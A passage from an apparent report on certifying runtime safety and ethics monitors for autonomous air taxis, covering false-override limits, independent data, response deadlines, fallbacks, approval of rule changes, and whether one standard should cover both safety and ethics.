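In the other 99 emergencies, the planner proposes a good site. If half of all false overrides are catastrophic, their limit is

10⁻⁵ × 0.99 × 0.5 × P(false override) = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰

P(false override) ≈ 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

The limit on false overrides is about 50 times stricter because the planner is usually right, so the monitor has many more chances to override a good decision than to miss a bad one. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor meets both limits, testers would need to run it on about 600 bad sites without a miss and about 30,000 good sites without a false override. A standard that limited only missed detections would omit the more demanding test.

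Most of these tests would have to run in simulation, which can hide problems. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for capturing space debris, with 20 requirements that researchers checked partly with runtime monitors. The monitors could detect faults the researchers injected, but experiments on physical hardware exposed limitations in requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation. An applicant with a landing monitor should therefore repeat some of the simulated cases in flight, at a safe height, and compare the results.

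UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products such as self-driving cars and light drones, provides a way to organise the evidence but does not supply the missing limits. The developer writes a safety case, and an assessor checks whether it covers the required topics well enough. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), also covers outside infrastructure and services if safety depends on them. For the air taxi, that would include the company that supplies its maps. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard sets no acceptable risk levels, no pass-or-fail criteria for safety and no requirements for "any ethical aspects of product behavior".

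### Independent data

If the planner and the monitor rely on the same out-of-date map, both can fail, however good their software is. Fenn and colleagues list data among the things designers can diversify, along with functions, physical parts and designs. They also note that official guidance describes eleven fail-safe design techniques, such as backups and warnings, and that a design usually needs at least two of them.

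The applicant should trace each input to its original source, because two map suppliers may have bought the same survey. The planner could count people in the field with an ordinary camera, and the monitor could use a thermal one. The applicant would still have to test cases where both might fail, such as people under trees.

Khan and Yairi point to ISO 13374 as a standard for how systems collect and communicate health data. A health module could use it to send a battery warning in a format that other modules can read. But a common format does not make the data independent. If the planner and the monitor rely on the same battery estimate and it is too high, both may accept a lake that the aircraft cannot reach.

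### Deadlines and fallbacks

In the air-taxi log, the override comes 1.9 seconds after the proposal. At 40 metres per second, the aircraft would fly 76 metres in that time. The acceptable delay depends on how long the aircraft can still reach the lake. If the lake is out of reach six seconds after the proposal and the designers reserve two seconds, the monitor has four seconds to respond.

One log entry of 1.9 seconds does not show that the monitor always meets that limit. The applicant would need to determine the longest possible delay, including when several alerts arrive together while the computer is busy with other work.

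The monitor also needs an instruction for a missed deadline. In the rule language that De Sanctis and colleagues use, a rule can require an action within a set time and specify another action if that time runs out. An air taxi's rule might require a new site within four seconds and otherwise keep the aircraft on course for the last site that the monitor accepted.

For cases with no acceptable option, an applicant might turn to IEEE 7009, which covers fail-safe design for autonomous systems. IEEE (2024) describes it as a baseline of methods and tools for developing and using fail-safe mechanisms. Wallace, who chairs the group that wrote it, calls it a requirement-based framework in *A Brief Introduction To The Evidence Base*. According to an earlier summary, IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, the standard would include procedures for certifying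 how well a system fails safely "on a scale from weak to strong". IEEE's summary of the published standard does not mention that scale, so an applicant should not count on having a grade to show the authority. IEEE authorised a follow-on project in November 2024, which Farrell and colleagues list as a forthcoming standard on interventions in anomalous behaviour, so it is worth watching for anyone who designs a monitor.

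Fail-safe design is easiest when the system has a safe state to enter, but an air taxi with a failed rotor has none. Khan and Yairi's limit on equipment failure would rule out both the field and the lake.

The combined standard should require proof that the monitor returns an action in every case. Developers could prove this by model checking if the list of landing sites and conditions is short. They would also need an approved way to rank the sites when landing at any of them would break a rule. If there were swimmers in the lake as well as people in the field, the site with fewer expected deaths might rank first, provided the public body had agreed to count passengers and bystanders equally.

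### Changing a rule in service

An approved rule may become wrong during an aircraft's life. A city may build a stadium near a landing site, or a legislature may change the protection it gives to people on the ground. Khan and Yairi accept that designers will have to keep updating the ethical constraints but propose no procedure for approving the updates.

Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023) observe in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* that most conventional methods assume developers can define the requirements completely before a system enters service. They call for assurance that continues during operation. In aviation, *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* finds that practical guidance for the operating phase is still vague or leaves the process to developers and operators.

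De Sanctis and colleagues make rules easy to change by keeping them in a model that the enforcement program consults as it runs. Their robot can therefore gain or lose a rule without a rewrite of its main program. This is convenient, but a small addition can have effects that its author did not intend. Take a no-fly rule with two exceptions, of which the last one that applies prevails:

- Stay out of the zone.
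- If the people on board need the route to survive, enter.
- If there is a crowd below, stay out.

Suppose an operator adds a third exception at the end, which lets the aircraft enter if the zone exists only to limit noise. For a noise zone, the decisions become:

| Emergency on board | Crowd below | Old decision | New decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Stay out | Enter |
| Yes | No | Enter | Enter |
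| No | Yes | Stay out | Enter |
| Yes | Yes | Stay out | Enter |

The operator wanted only the change in the first row, but the new exception also cancels the protection for crowds because it comes last. If the operator places it before the crowd exception, only the first row changes. Each new yes-or-no condition doubles the number of cases, but a computer can compare the old and new rules in every case and list the differences for people to review.

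The approval a change needs should depend on what is changing. A corrected zone boundary could go through the process for other navigation data. A new limit, such as 10 percentage points in place of 15, would go back to the public body that approved the old one. A new exception would also need another review of the hazard assessment. Operators should install changes only between flights, and the whole fleet should adopt a new limit on the same date so that two identical air taxis don't select different sites in the same emergency.

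*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* argues that systems should negotiate ethical preferences while they operate, within fixed legal and ethical limits, because contexts and stakeholders vary. This might work for the paper's example of an environmental monitoring drone, if the worst result were a noisier route. It is a poor fit for an emergency landing, because the aircraft has no time to consult the people on the ground and could settle on a trade-off that nobody has approved.

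### The field-or-lake landing

The next table applies the seven objectives to the air taxi. The 15-point limit, the error limits and the four-second deadline are the illustrative figures from the examples above.

| Objective | Entry for the landing | What Khan and Yairi's case provides |
|---|---|---|
| Decision failure | The aircraft lands among people when the approved rule required another site within reach | Scores for public safety, but no failure condition |
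| Approved rule | Avoid bystanders unless this costs passengers more than 15 points of survival. The lake costs 10, so choose the lake | Equal weights and a penalty of 0.3, with no approver |
| Error limits | Miss at most 1 bad site in 200, and block at most 1 good site in 10,000 | No limits |
| Independent data | Thermal camera for the monitor, ordinary camera for the planner, separate battery estimates | No source for the bystander risk |
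| Response time | Override within 4 seconds in the worst case | 1.9 seconds in one logged run |
| Fallback | If there are people at both sites, choose the one with fewer expected deaths | A priority order that puts passengers and bystanders in one class |
| Rule changes | Store the 15-point limit as a numbered version, and change it only on the ground after approval | Recognition that the rules will need updates |

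### Should one standard cover both?

A combined standard could make safety targets less clear. Khan and Yairi add missed failures and ethical violations into a single measure, "combined integrity losses". A design with 3 missed failures and 10 ethical violations scores 13, while one with 1 missed failure and 15 violations scores 16. The second design looks worse even though it misses fewer failures. An authority that accepted such a total would let a manufacturer make up for weak fault detection by reducing ethical violations.

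A combined standard could also double the number of approvals needed for a change. To change the 15-point limit, a manufacturer would need approval from the public body and then from the aviation authority. If it sold the aircraft in both the United States and Europe, it would need four approvals, and a dangerous rule might stay in use while it waited.

The most serious objection is that a combined standard could present a political choice as an engineering one. In a technical document, a limit of 15 points would look like the result of a calculation. A committee of engineers would write it, and residents would probably hear of it only after an accident. Existing standards give some support for keeping safety and ethics separate, since UL 4600 excludes the ethics of a product's behaviour and IEEE 7000 leaves the details of safety to others.

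But if a standard omits the choice, the aircraft's software will still contain one. The planner in the air-taxi case counts only the passengers' survival, which amounts to a weight of 1 for passengers and 0 for everyone else. Its developers could show under DO-178C that the program applies those weights correctly, and the severity grades would not reveal them either. The people in the field would bear the extra risk under a rule that no public body had seen.

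This is a strong reason to require an explicit, approved rule, but the rule does not have to be in the same document as the safety methods. The recommended practice could require the applicant to identify the rule and the public body that approved it and, separately, to meet every safety target. The public body would publish the rule. The aviation authority could then reject an air taxi that blocks too many good sites without taking a position on the 15 points, and residents could challenge the 15 points without disputing a fault tree. A manufacturer would still need both approvals for a new limit, which is reasonable for a decision about who bears the risk.
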